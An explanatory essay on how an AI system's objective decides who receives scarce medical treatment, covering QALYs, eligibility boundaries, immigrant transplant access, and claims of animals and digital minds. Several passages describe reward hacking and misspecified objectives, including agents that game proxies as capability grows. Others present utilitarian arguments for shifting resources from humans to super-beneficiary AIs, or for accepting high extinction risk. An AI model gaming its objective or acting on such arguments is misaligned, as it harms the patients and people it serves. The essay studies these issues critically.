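# Whose welfare an AI system should count when it allocates medical treatment

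## How an AI system's objective decides who is treated

Medical resource allocation is the division of limited treatments, staff, equipment and money among the people who could benefit from them. Every health system does this because none has enough for everyone. About 100,000 people are on the US transplant waiting list at any given time, most of them waiting for a kidney, while surgeons performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). Money is also limited, so a public health service that spends more on one drug has less to spend on others.

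What makes such a division fair is a question of distributive justice, the branch of political philosophy about how benefits and burdens should be shared. Philosophers developed it mainly for governments and economies. Gabriel (2022) argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that it also applies to some AI systems, for the reasons the philosopher John Rawls gave for applying it to major institutions. Systems that help decide who gets welfare payments, insurance or credit deeply affect people's life chances, and they can worsen existing inequality if left unchecked. Gabriel concludes that a company's private goals cannot justify using such a system in public life, and that whoever deploys it owes the public a reason that people with different moral beliefs could accept.

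An AI system that helps allocate treatment has an objective, which is the quantity its designers built it to maximize or minimize. A patient's chance of treatment can depend on how the designers define that quantity.

### Where algorithms already affect treatment

Software has long been used to match donated organs with patients. In the US, the organisations that recover organs enter each one into a national matching system, which lists possible recipients in order of priority. The transplant team then accepts or declines the organ. One large study, cited by ABC News, found that how quickly a patient gets a kidney varies roughly 16-fold between centres. In the UK, patients are ranked for donated livers by a score of predicted benefit. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Bhat, 2026) describes work on using machine learning to match organs with patients and predict survival, along with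 speakers' warnings about data quality, fairness and the need for clinicians to oversee the results.

Coverage decisions are more contested. Since January 2026, patients in six US states who use traditional Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Private companies review the requests under a pilot called WISeR, and the government invited them to use AI. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, reports that the companies earn a percentage of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim. A human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, reads about 1,000 pages of government records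 as evidence of widespread delays and denials, with reports of patient harm. Hanson is more cautious about a later batch of letters from regulators, which do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care. Delays are easier to document. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two weeks from start to finish.

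Researchers have proposed systems that would rank patients by expected benefit in triage, the sorting of patients when beds or staff are short. Language models can affect treatment indirectly, because a chatbot's advice can influence who goes to a doctor and what they ask for. OpenAI says over 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (IT之家, 2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) found that Americans' reasons include making their own diagnoses and learning more about lab results.

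### Welfare and the QALY

Welfare means how well a person's life goes for that person. Health systems usually try to measure only the part of it that medicine can change, and the most common unit is the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY. NICE, the body that recommends which treatments the National Health Service in England should fund, counts one year of life in perfect health as one QALY. A year in poorer health counts as a fraction of a QALY, equal to a health score where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead.

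The scores come from a questionnaire in which patients rate their own mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. A formula turns the answers into one number that reflects how the general public values each state of health. Some states score below zero. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives the example of an invented patient, aged 55, whose long-term condition gives her a score of 0.61. Without treatment, she would live three more years, which is 0.61 × 3 = 1.83 QALYs. With a new treatment, she would live five years with a score of 0.97, which is 0.97 × 5 = 4.85 QALYs. The treatment therefore adds 3.02 QALYs, with 1.08 from better health in the three years she would have lived anyway and 1.94 from the two extra years.

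The QALY is attractive because it puts a hip replacement and a cancer drug on one scale. NICE divides a treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings and compares the result with a threshold, which has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY since April 2026.

### The allocation problem as a formula

With a unit of benefit in hand, the whole problem fits on one line:

$$\max_{x}\ \sum_{i \in P} w_i\, b_i\, x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i} c_i\, x_i \le B \quad \text{and} \quad x \in F$$

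The system chooses whom to treat to maximize the weighted total benefit, without overspending or breaking any other rule. The symbols mean the following.

- $x_i$ is the decision about person $i$: 1 for treatment, 0 for none. The list of all these decisions is $x$.
- $P$ is the counted population, made up of every beneficiary. A beneficiary is anyone whose benefit enters the objective for its own sake.
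- $b_i$ is the benefit that person $i$ would get from treatment, here in QALYs.
- $w_i$ is the weight on that benefit. A weight of 2 makes each QALY count double.
- $c_i$ is the cost of treating person $i$, and $B$ is the budget.
- $F$ is the set of allocations that satisfy the remaining constraints, meaning limits the system must respect even when breaking them would raise the total.

The cost sum includes everyone who might be treated, whether or not they are in $P$. Treating someone outside $P$ therefore uses money without adding to the total.

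*Beyond Accuracy* (Ferzana, 2026) describes hospital care in nearly this form, with a separate capacity limit for each resource, such as beds or scanner slots. The AI estimates $b_i$, since nobody can observe beforehand what difference a bed will make to a patient. Constraints can also protect people as well as budgets. *How to do (or not to do)… health resource allocations* (Stuart, Fraser-Hurt and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a diabetes programme that must bring the disease under control in at least a fixed number of adolescents, whatever else it achieves. The formula above leaves out that one person's benefit may depend on who else gets treated. In the paper's other example, vaccination, a dose for a younger adult can prevent an infection in an older one.

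Combining benefits to different people into one ranking of options is called aggregation. If every weight is 1, the formula becomes the utilitarian sum, under which the best allocation is the one with the largest total benefit, whoever receives it. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) adopts this rule and acknowledges its main limitation. The rule ranks a world in which half the people have welfare 1 and half have 0 the same as a world in which everyone has 0.5.

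Some institutions do not use equal weights. NICE multiplies QALY gains by 1.2 for moderately severe conditions and by 1.7 for highly severe ones, so the 3.02 QALYs above could count as 5.13. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) models the allocation of ventilators with a set of possible weightings. For each policy, the planner calculates the weighted total of survival chances under every weighting in the set and judges the policy by the lowest total. If the set contains only equal weights, the planner uses the utilitarian sum.

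### A hundred people against ten

The three-group example is an invented case that shows the effect the sum can have. The basic result needs only two of the groups, A and B. The budget is 100 units, every weight is 1, and both groups are in the counted population.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 10 |
| Without treatment | live on in poorer health | die |
| Gain per person | 0.2 in health score for 10 years = 2 QALYs | 20 years at score 0.5 = 10 QALYs |
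| Cost per person | 1 unit | 10 units |
| Cost of treating the whole group | 100 units | 100 units |
| Total gain | 200 QALYs | 100 QALYs |

An AI system that maximizes the utilitarian sum spends all 100 units on group A. Splitting the money would lower the total, because treating one person in B gains 10 QALYs but displaces ten people in A, who lose 20 between them. So a hundred people in A get a moderate improvement in their health, and ten people in B die who could have lived twenty more years each.

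Someone who inspected this system for prejudice against B would find none. The objective gives B's QALYs the same weight as anyone's, and each member of B stands to gain five times as much from treatment as a member of A. The system favors A because treating A yields 2 QALYs per unit of money and treating B yields 1. Some readers will find this result correct, and others will find it monstrous.

### Four ways to lose treatment

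Group B is outweighed because the total benefit elsewhere is larger, even though the sum counts B's benefit in full. The formula shows three other ways the same outcome can occur, and they need different fixes.

If a group is outside $P$, its members add nothing to the total, however much they would gain from treatment. Measuring their benefit more accurately does not change this.

Members of a group may be in $P$ but have a low $b_i$, because the system measures or predicts that treatment will do them little good. Heinrichs's *Hammer or Measuring Tape?* describes an older US policy that aimed to get the most QALYs from each transplanted kidney. Most donors were white Americans, and kidneys survive longer when the tissue of donor and recipient matches well, so people of colour received fewer transplants, although the rule did not mention ethnic background. This can happen even when the prediction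 is accurate. The prediction can also be wrong, and Webb (2025), in *Healthcare Resource Allocation, Machine Learning, and Distributive Justice*, therefore treats the choice of whose records go into the training data as itself a matter of distributive justice.

An AI system may predict or optimise a proxy target, which is a measurable quantity used in place of the benefit people want. Heinrichs describes NarxCare, a US monitoring system meant to detect misuse of prescription drugs. It counted visits to several doctors, long journeys and cash payments as signs of misuse, and its score did not include how much pain a patient was in. Doctors then began to consult NarxCare when deciding whether to prescribe pain medication, and people who lived far from specialists, or needed several of them, lost access to adequate care.

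Value specification is the task of writing or training into a system an objective that matches what people think it should aim at. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, compare designers to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a medical example, in which a program controls insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Given a proxy objective that puts the cost of insulin and hospital visits first, the program learns to keep costs down and fails to minimise the risk to the patient's health. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that a model has no way to distinguish a proxy from the task behind it, so nothing in the program could flag the mistake.

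### Whose welfare, and whose opinions

The people whose welfare an objective counts, who make up $P$, may differ from the people whose opinions decide what the objective is. The second group chooses $P$, the weights, the constraints and the scale of benefit. For example, healthy adults who may have nothing to gain can answer a survey about severity weights, but newborns can't, even though their welfare is at stake.

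The QALY already mixes patients' welfare with public opinion. Patients report their own condition, but the public's valuations are used to turn those reports into a score. Public opinion therefore helps to decide how much ten years of relief is worth to someone in group A, though the calculation leaves out the welfare of the people who gave the opinions. Using opinions also requires decisions about whose to include, how to measure them and how to combine them, which the researcher Seth Baum calls standing, measurement and aggregation.

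One influential answer to who should set the rules is procedural. Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed that a body which limits care must publish its decisions and reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, allow appeals and revision, and submit to regulation that enforces these requirements. Heinrichs discusses two objections. Alex Friedman doubts that agreeing on the relevant reasons settles much, because people can disagree just as stubbornly about how much weight to give each one. Heinrichs's own objection is more fundamental, and the kidney policy illustrates it. Fair-minded people could well have accepted "the most QALYs per organ" as a relevant reason while also agreeing that ethnic background should not affect access, yet under the rule it did. Heinrichs wants to keep the procedure and also measure what each rule does to each group, possibly with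 AI tools. That seems right, because a fair procedure for choosing the objective does not show who will go untreated under it.

### What greater capability changes

A more capable system can improve outcomes. Ferzana simulated an emergency department with 500 patients, 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds, and gave competing policies equally accurate predictions. The policy that explicitly maximised severity-weighted benefit scored 18–25% higher than one that treated patients above a fixed risk threshold, and its lead grew as resources got scarcer. But the score used the same measure of benefit that the winning policy maximised, so the simulation shows how well optimisation serves a written objective without testing whether that objective was a good one.

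When an objective leaves out some people's welfare, a more capable system can harm them more. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings and scored them on the true goal. In one setting, cars had to merge onto a highway, and the proxy was average speed instead of average journey time. Smaller models let the car on the ramp merge, but larger ones stopped it and left its passengers stuck, because average speed was higher if that car never joined the traffic. As capability increased, the true score fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell suddenly. The study supports only a tendency, because the other four proxies showed no such decline and the agents were tiny by the standards of 2026.

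Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a mathematical reason to expect this tendency. Suppose people care about $L$ features of the world, the objective includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$, and all the features compete for the same resources. If the optimiser settles on a final state, every feature missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the optimiser could score better by moving some of its resources to a feature in the objective. In the allocation problem, the health of a group outside $P$ is a missing feature, and it is at its lowest level when the group gets no treatment.

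*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes produces catastrophe because it is competent, where random behaviour would have been safe. A program that assigns beds from a fixed menu of options has far fewer strategies available than the agent in the proofs, but greater capability still makes harm from a flawed objective more likely. A doctor with a rough points table, who can see that ten patients are about to die, may depart from it. A stronger optimiser follows the written objective more exactly, and does so in every hospital that uses it, so an omission that clinicians would have corrected case by case can persist.

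Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a remedy in which people revise the objective at regular intervals. This restores the gains in their model, but it depends on somebody noticing what the objective leaves out. WISeR seems to provide a similar safeguard by requiring a clinician to review each denial, but Hanson reports that the US Government Accountability Office concluded the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. Even with better staffing, checking individual refusals against the written objective would not show what it leaves out. A reviewer who did this for group B would find that the system had applied the objective correctly every time.

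## Members, residents, outsiders and future patients

Everyone in groups A and B belonged to the counted population $P$, so the system at least counted the effects of treatment on them. Many people who could benefit from a health system's money are not in its counted population. A designer has to decide which humans the objective includes, even leaving aside animals and AI systems, whose claims raise separate problems.

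### How people enter the counted population

Often nobody deliberately decides whose welfare an AI system should count, and it defaults to the people already covered by the organisation that runs it. An insurer's system counts the insurer's members, and an organ-matching system counts the people on the waiting list. Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, covers over 81 million people and selects them by income, residency, citizenship and immigration status, according to KFF's *How States Verify Citizenship and Immigration Status in Medicaid* (2026).

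Such a boundary can move while everyone's health stays the same. Until the end of September 2026, a low-income refugee could qualify for Medicaid. Since 1 October, federal law has restricted it to green card holders, certain Cuban and Haitian immigrants, citizens of three Pacific island nations living in the US, and, in some states, other lawfully resident children and pregnant adults. Georgetown CCF's *New Immigrant Eligibility Restrictions Coming to Federally Funded Health Coverage* (2025) estimated that 1.4 million lawfully present immigrants would lose some form of federally funded coverage. *Thousands of immigrants with legal status lose Medicaid coverage* (Zein, 2026) reports that hundreds of thousands had lost Medicaid by late November, and *Hundreds of thousands of immigrants face Medicare loss from Big Beautiful Bill* (LaPointe, 2026) describes a similar loss of Medicare due by February.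 A system that maximised the health of Medicaid members would have stopped counting those who lost Medicaid as soon as their coverage ended, with no change to its code.

Coverage can also depend on where a patient lives. In late 2025, seven states and Washington, D.C. used their own money to cover some immigrant adults, according to the Commonwealth Fund, so two refugees with the same kidney disease can have different coverage because they live in different states.

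Whether a person is counted can also depend on whether they have a medical record. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to search its files for patients who would gain from a new programme. The system won't score someone who has never been able to afford a visit, because the hospital has no file on them.

### Adding group C

Group C in the three-group example is outside the scheme. Its 50 people cost 1 unit each to treat and would each gain 4 years in full health, or 4 QALYs. While C is outside $P$, the system gives all 100 units to A, as before. If the designers include C in $P$ with full weight, each unit spent on C yields 4 QALYs, compared with 2 for A and 1 for B. The system then treats everyone in C and spends the remaining 50 units on half of A.

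| | C outside $P$ | C inside $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| People treated in A | 100 | 50 |
| People treated in C | 0 | 50 |
| QALYs gained by A | 200 | 100 |
| QALYs gained by C | 0 | 200 |
| Total QALYs | 200 | 300 |

Including C raises the total by half. The whole loss falls on 50 people in A, who stay in poorer health for ten years. Taxpayers pay nothing extra, because the budget is the same. With 150 units the scheme could have treated all of A and C, so a government that widens eligibility without adding money is choosing to impose the loss on existing patients. Group B gets nothing in either case.

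Here, counting outsiders at a reduced weight leads to treating all or none of them, rather than a compromise. If C's benefits have weight $w$, a unit spent on C yields $4w$. All 50 people get treatment when $w$ is above 0.5, and none do when it is below.

Insiders may also refuse to take part. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models regions that merge their waiting lists. Merging can help every region, because an organ that would be wasted in one may suit a patient in another. But a utilitarian policy that treats all patients equally often takes so many organs from high-supply regions that they would do better alone. Okada proposes adjusting patients' priority so that redistribution stays within the gains from merging, which leaves no region noticeably worse off. This remedy could not spare group A, because C brings nothing to the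 pool and any unit C receives is one that A loses.

### Do members have a stronger claim?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) traces the modern debate to a restriction in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls argued that inequalities are unjust unless they benefit the worst-off, but he applied this principle only within a single state. Thomas Pogge objected that nationality is "just one further deep contingency", like race, gender or social class. Nobody earns a birthplace, so if inherited privilege is unjust under a theory, privilege based on nationality should be too. Charles Beitz argued that international trade already makes the world one scheme of cooperation, so social obligations do not end at national borders.

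On this cosmopolitan view, C belongs in $P$, but this does not imply that 50 people in A should lose treatment. Pogge and Beitz wanted to extend a principle about the worst-off, and someone can accept their argument about who counts while rejecting the utilitarian sum.

Brian Barry objected to the argument from trade by noting that prehistoric peoples exchanged pottery and weapons over long distances, and nobody thinks this gave them duties of fair play towards one another. If trade is not enough, defenders of special duties need to name something that members share and outsiders lack. Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, proposes political responsibility. A state forces its laws on its citizens and also acts in their name, so they are both subject to the system and, in a sense, its joint authors. The state therefore owes them a justification for the inequalities it produces.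 Andrea Sangiovanni points instead to reciprocity between the people who sustain a state together. David Miller and other nationalists hold that communities need members who put the community first, and that people flourish through ties to a particular culture.

Nagel thinks everyone, including outsiders, has a humanitarian claim to relief from extreme suffering and to protection of basic rights. *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* explains that humanitarian duties stop once people's basic needs are met, whereas duties between citizens involve comparing how well each of them does. In the allocation formula, members' benefits would enter the sum, and a constraint in $F$ would guarantee outsiders a minimum. Whether anyone in C got treatment would then depend on whether four more years of life fell within that minimum.

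Critics have attacked each of these supports. Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, challenge the idea that global justice requires a global state. Tan (2006), in *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries*, argues that the reasons for equality within a state apply globally. Heaney (2016), in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, disputes Sangiovanni's factual claim that the relevant kind of reciprocity exists only within states. Reciprocity also has difficulty accounting for some citizens. A citizen with a severe lifelong disability may never pay tax or work in a public service, yet few people would leave her out of $P$. Defenders can answer that she counts because she belongs to the cooperating society, whatever she contributes, but then contribution no longer explains why she belongs.

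These arguments support some preference for members, but not giving an outsider's benefit zero weight, as the sum does for everyone outside $P$.

### Organ transplants for migrants without legal status

Organs make a good test case because some of them come from the people whose membership is in dispute. In the US, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the allocation rules. Its *Ensuring Adherence to International Organ Transplantation Policy*, a June 2026 letter to transplant centres, repeats that citizenship and residency "must not be considered" when allocating organs from deceased donors. OPTN does not try to determine whether a patient is in the country legally, and its 2021 guidance states that this is outside its function. The official rule for people on the waiting list is therefore close to the cosmopolitan one.

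Getting onto the list is harder, because a transplant recipient needs years of drugs and check-ups, and centres require evidence that the patient can get them. *Undocumented immigrants and advanced heart failure therapies* explains that migrants without legal status generally qualify only for Emergency Medicaid, which does not pay for transplants. According to Bioethics Today's *Does Our Organ Transplant System Exploit Undocumented Immigrants?*, a centre may then turn a patient down because it expects a worse outcome without follow-up care. The patient's exclusion from the population an insurer counts thus lowers the hospital's prediction of their benefit, $b_i$, and so looks like a medical judgement.

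UCSF (2019) estimates that migrants without legal status make up about 3% of deceased organ donors and less than 0.5% of recipients. The figures are estimates because the transplant network does not record legal status. Better evidence about the cause of this gap comes from Illinois, Minnesota and Massachusetts, which widened coverage for kidney transplants between 2013 and 2023. After the changes, presumed undocumented immigrants rose from 1.87% to 2.72% of the waiting list, according to Healio's *Kidney transplant access increased for non-citizens in three states after policy change* (2025). Once listed, they were as likely as citizens to receive a deceased donor's kidney. This before-and-after comparison can't prove that coverage caused the whole rise, but it suggests that the main barrier is getting onto the waiting list, before the matching algorithm runs.

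The worry about outcomes has some force for a patient who will have no follow-up care, but much less as a claim about migrants in general. *Outcomes Among Undocumented Immigrant Kidney Transplant Recipients in California* (Eguchi, Tantisattamo and colleagues, 2023) compared 446 patients and found no difference in adjusted graft loss between undocumented immigrants and US residents. All of them had passed a centre's screening, so the study can't show how uninsured patients would fare. Refusing a transplant also has consequences. According to the three-state study, uninsured patients often rely on emergency dialysis, which costs more and leaves them in worse health.

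Cosmopolitans would put migrants without legal status on the transplant list, and most arguments for special duties to members also support including them. These migrants live under the state's laws and generally pay Social Security taxes, and some of them donate organs. Bioethics Today calls it a violation of reciprocity to ask people for their organs at death while refusing them transplants in life. Nagel's account is less clear, because these migrants are subject to the laws but cannot vote and have hardly helped to make them. The most direct argument for excluding them is that a state owes full membership only to people it has agreed to admit. That argument is hard to reconcile with a donation system that accepts their organs regardless of immigration status.

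The cosmopolitan and reciprocity views disagree about a patient who lives abroad and travels to the US for an organ. The cosmopolitan view counts this patient's need the same as a resident's, while the reciprocity view gives the patient a weaker claim because neither the patient nor the patient's neighbours donate to the American pool. OPTN's letter takes a middle position, forbidding contracts with foreign governments but letting individual doctors refer individual patients, who then compete on the same terms as everyone else. The network is now reviewing that policy.

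### Patients nobody can name yet

A health service can spend money on treating patients in hospital or on preventing disease in people who feel well. Suppose a vaccine given to a million people will save ten lives, and nobody knows whose. Philosophers and economists call these statistical lives, and contrast them with identified lives, such as ten named patients in intensive care. If $b_i$ is expected benefit, the utilitarian sum is the same for saving either group, provided each death prevented saves the same number of QALYs.

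Many people feel a stronger duty to patients in intensive care than to people who would receive a vaccine. One defence is that each patient has a claim to a whole life, whereas each vaccine recipient has a claim only to a 1-in-100,000 chance of being saved. But ten of those recipients will die without the vaccine, and each will lose as much as a patient in intensive care. Better prediction strengthens this objection, because if an AI model could identify the ten, their claims would grow even though their need had not changed. A system that favoured identified patients would also tend to favour people with detailed medical records. A doctor may owe something special to the patient in front of her, but that is a poor reason to build the same preference into a system that allocates treatment for a whole population.

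Medical research raises a further problem because many of the people it would help do not exist yet. A person-affecting view, as Bostrom (2026) uses the term in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the interests of existing people. An impersonal view also considers everyone who might exist in the future, including people whose existence depends on what we choose. Many person-affecting philosophers would also count a child who does not exist yet but will be born in 2040 whatever the health service does. But Derek Parfit pointed out that large policies change who meets whom and when they conceive, so over a long enough period, few of the people born under one policy would also have been born under another.

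Bostrom applies the person-affecting view to a much larger decision, when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The paper compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In its simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine holds everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability $x$, it raises life expectancy when

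$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Delay can make the launch safer, but people die while they wait. Let $p_0$ be the initial risk, $r$ the rate at which safety work reduces it, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best waiting time is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1},$$

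or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The formula then recommends waiting about nine years and launching with a risk of roughly 19% that everyone dies. More elaborate versions of the model discount distant years, allow for better quality of life, or give each extra year less value than the one before. They often favour reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

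The result depends heavily on who is in $P$. If everyone dies, the model counts a loss of about 40 years for each living person and nothing for the generations who would have followed. On an impersonal view, those generations could dominate the calculation, and Bostrom cites his own 2003 paper, which showed that very long delays can be best if they reduce the risk of extinction. Among existing people, those who are old or seriously ill gain from an earlier launch, while the young can wait longer. Concern for relatives does little to settle this conflict, because grandparents and grandchildren care about each other.

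Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Another objection does not depend on future generations. Bostrom allows $x$ to be read as the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, the simple model would justify letting 97 of every 100 people die so that the other three could live for 1,400 years each, because $3 \times 1400$ is more than $100 \times 40$. The versions in which extra years lose value are more cautious, but they still trade some people's lives for others' longevity.

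The paper implies that counting only existing people does not always favour treatment today over ordinary medical research, since research that pays off within their lifetimes can benefit them more.

### Dependants, carers and health workers

So far $b_i$ has meant what patient $i$ gains from treatment. Other people may gain too. A nurse who recovers during an epidemic can go back to saving patients, and a father who recovers can go on raising his children. A designer could include these effects by replacing $b_i$ with

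$$b_i + \sum_{j \in P,\ j \neq i} s_{ij},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the benefit to person $j$ of treating person $i$. A utilitarian would call it a mistake to leave them out, because the nurse's future patients and the father's children are already in $P$.

Wai (2024), in *Drug Shortage and Ethical Issues*, reproduces a framework that Ezekiel Emanuel and Govind Persad drew from the COVID-19 pandemic. It includes two reasons for giving people priority. Instrumental value favours people who will be able to reduce harm to others, while reciprocity favours people who took on burdens to deal with the health problem. A nurse who caught the virus at work but will not recover before the epidemic ends has a claim based on reciprocity but not on instrumental value. In this framework, instrumental value matters only as a way of achieving the other values.

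The main objection is that this ranks patients by their usefulness. Take two people with the same illness and the same prospects, one with three children and the other living alone. If $s_{ij}$ counts, the person living alone is treated second. The same thing happens at each later shortage, most often to people who are old, disabled or isolated. The extra term can also far outweigh the original one. A surgeon might save hundreds of people over a career, and the surgeon's own health, or any other patient's, would count for very little in comparison.

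Defenders of priority for health workers reply that it implies nothing about the worth of the workers' lives. If one dose of an antidote can go either to a nurse who can then give out the remaining doses or to someone who can't, treating the nurse first also helps the other patients. This argument is convincing when the benefit is direct and goes to people in the same emergency, but it is harder to explain why it should apply only in those cases. Restricting $s_{ij}$ to health benefits would exclude a patient's salary, but not the care a daughter gives to keep her mother out of hospital.

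A narrow exception seems easiest to defend. It would give priority to patients whose roles the emergency requires, only while the emergency lasts and only if they are likely to return to work in time. Parents and carers would get no priority, which would harm the people who depend on them, but no official would have to judge whose family needs them most. AI may make this limit harder to keep. A triage committee would struggle to estimate $s_{ij}$ for each patient, but a system with access to employment and family records could attempt it for everyone. A language model might also give weight to a patient's children or nationality without being told to.

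## Whether animals and AI systems should compete with patients for resources

Every candidate for treatment so far has been human, but the allocation formula doesn't require this. The counted population $P$ can include any being whose life can go well or badly for it. If it includes animals or AI systems, patients have to compete with them for money.

The argument that such beings could take resources away from patients has four premises:

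1. Some non-human beings have welfare, or will have it.
2. A unit of welfare counts equally, whoever has it.
3. Some of these beings turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans do.
4. The best allocation is the one with the largest total welfare.

If all four are true, a system that controls the resources should favour the efficient beings. Human patients as a whole would then be in group B's position: their benefits would count in full but still be outweighed. A program that only assigns hospital beds could not do this, because it cannot send resources to data centres or farms. The conflict would arise for a government, or a far more powerful AI system, that divided money, land and electricity between hospitals and everything else.

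### Do animals and AI systems have welfare?

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Philosophers widely accept that a sentient being's interests matter morally. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* cites broad agreement that vertebrates and many invertebrates are sentient.

There is no agreement about whether AI systems can feel anything. The DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), denies that they do, and criticises Anthropic for training its Claude models on a document that describes their moral status as uncertain. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, leave the possibility open but think the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. They add that even if a system of today's kind were conscious, it would lack the right sort of consciousness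 for personhood, partly because such systems work in swarms. Personhood is separate from welfare, though. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky legislator plans a bill to confirm that AI cannot be a person, but animals can suffer even though they are not legal persons either.

Experiments have not settled whether AI systems feel anything. *What should AI be to us?* (Ford, 2026) describes studies suggesting that language models can access and use some of their own thoughts, which is different from feeling. Other work found that models behave differently when they represent the concept of pain. *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* (Naaman and Pasquale, 2026) argues that no test can show by itself that what it detects is consciousness, because someone must still interpret the result. A designer therefore has to work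 with a probability that a system is conscious, and people will disagree about that probability.

### Does equal welfare count equally?

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) offers a principle in support of the second premise: if two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. The principle is hard to deny for an exact digital copy of a human mind, but it doesn't cover comparisons between a patient and a chicken, or between a patient and an AI whose mind is unlike any animal's.

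Shelly Kagan holds that the same amount of suffering matters more in a being with higher moral status, which depends on its psychological capacities. This view gives human patients priority over chickens. But an AI could have those capacities to a superhuman degree, and Kagan accepts that its moral status could then be higher than ours. Shulman and Bostrom call such a being a "super-patient".

### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

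In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a being that gains far more welfare from any sacrifice people make for it than they lose. Utilitarianism seems to require everyone to give the monster everything. Derek Parfit replied that we can hardly imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human life, but that a very large population could produce a similar result.

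Shulman and Bostrom argue that AI could make the monster real. They find the name pejorative and use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving welfare from resources. They list nine routes to this:

- Software can copy itself quickly, so digital minds could soon outnumber humans.
- A digital mind might cost much less to sustain than a human body.
- It might run thousands of times faster, fitting many years of experience into one calendar year.
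- Engineers could let it feel good more of the time, without boredom or tolerance.
- They could also make its pleasures more intense than any a human brain can produce.
- It could have preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy.
- It could have preferences of superhuman strength, though comparing strength between minds is difficult.
- It could achieve more of the other things that some theories count as welfare, such as knowledge and friendship.
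- A mind much larger or smaller than ours might produce more welfare for its cost.

In one of their examples, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. The choice is then between one month of human life and ten years of digital life, a ratio of 1 to 120.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that the list mixes single minds that use resources better than we do with large groups of minds that outweigh us together. Fast copying belongs to the second case. The difference matters because someone can refuse to close a hospital for one blissful machine, yet be less sure about refusing if closing it would save a million digital minds with ordinary lives.

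Rejecting the fourth premise helps only partly, because Shulman and Bostrom show that other common principles cause similar problems. If every digital mind had an equal right to a basic income, rapid copying would push the payment below what a human needs to survive. An equal right to publicly funded care would strain a health budget in the same way. A later section weighs the general case for and against summing benefits.

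"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" discusses super-beneficiaries, digital minds that would gain far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. By simple utilitarian reasoning, the paper says, we ought to give them everything and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. The paper doesn't recommend this. It compares three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, or giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For someone who wants the most total wellbeing, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as the second. For humans, it might be at least 90% as good as the first, because digital minds could make the world astronomically richer.

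That second estimate depends on growth, because a 0.01% share equals all of today's resources only after the total has grown 10,000-fold. If a health service split a budget of 100 units the same way now, patients would get 0.01 units, too little to treat one person in any of the three groups.

### The campaign against utilitarians at AI companies

AI Frontiers' essay *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026) claims that many influential people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, and that this could lead them to risk human extinction for the sake of vast numbers of happy AIs. It proposes that the US government eventually block their influence.

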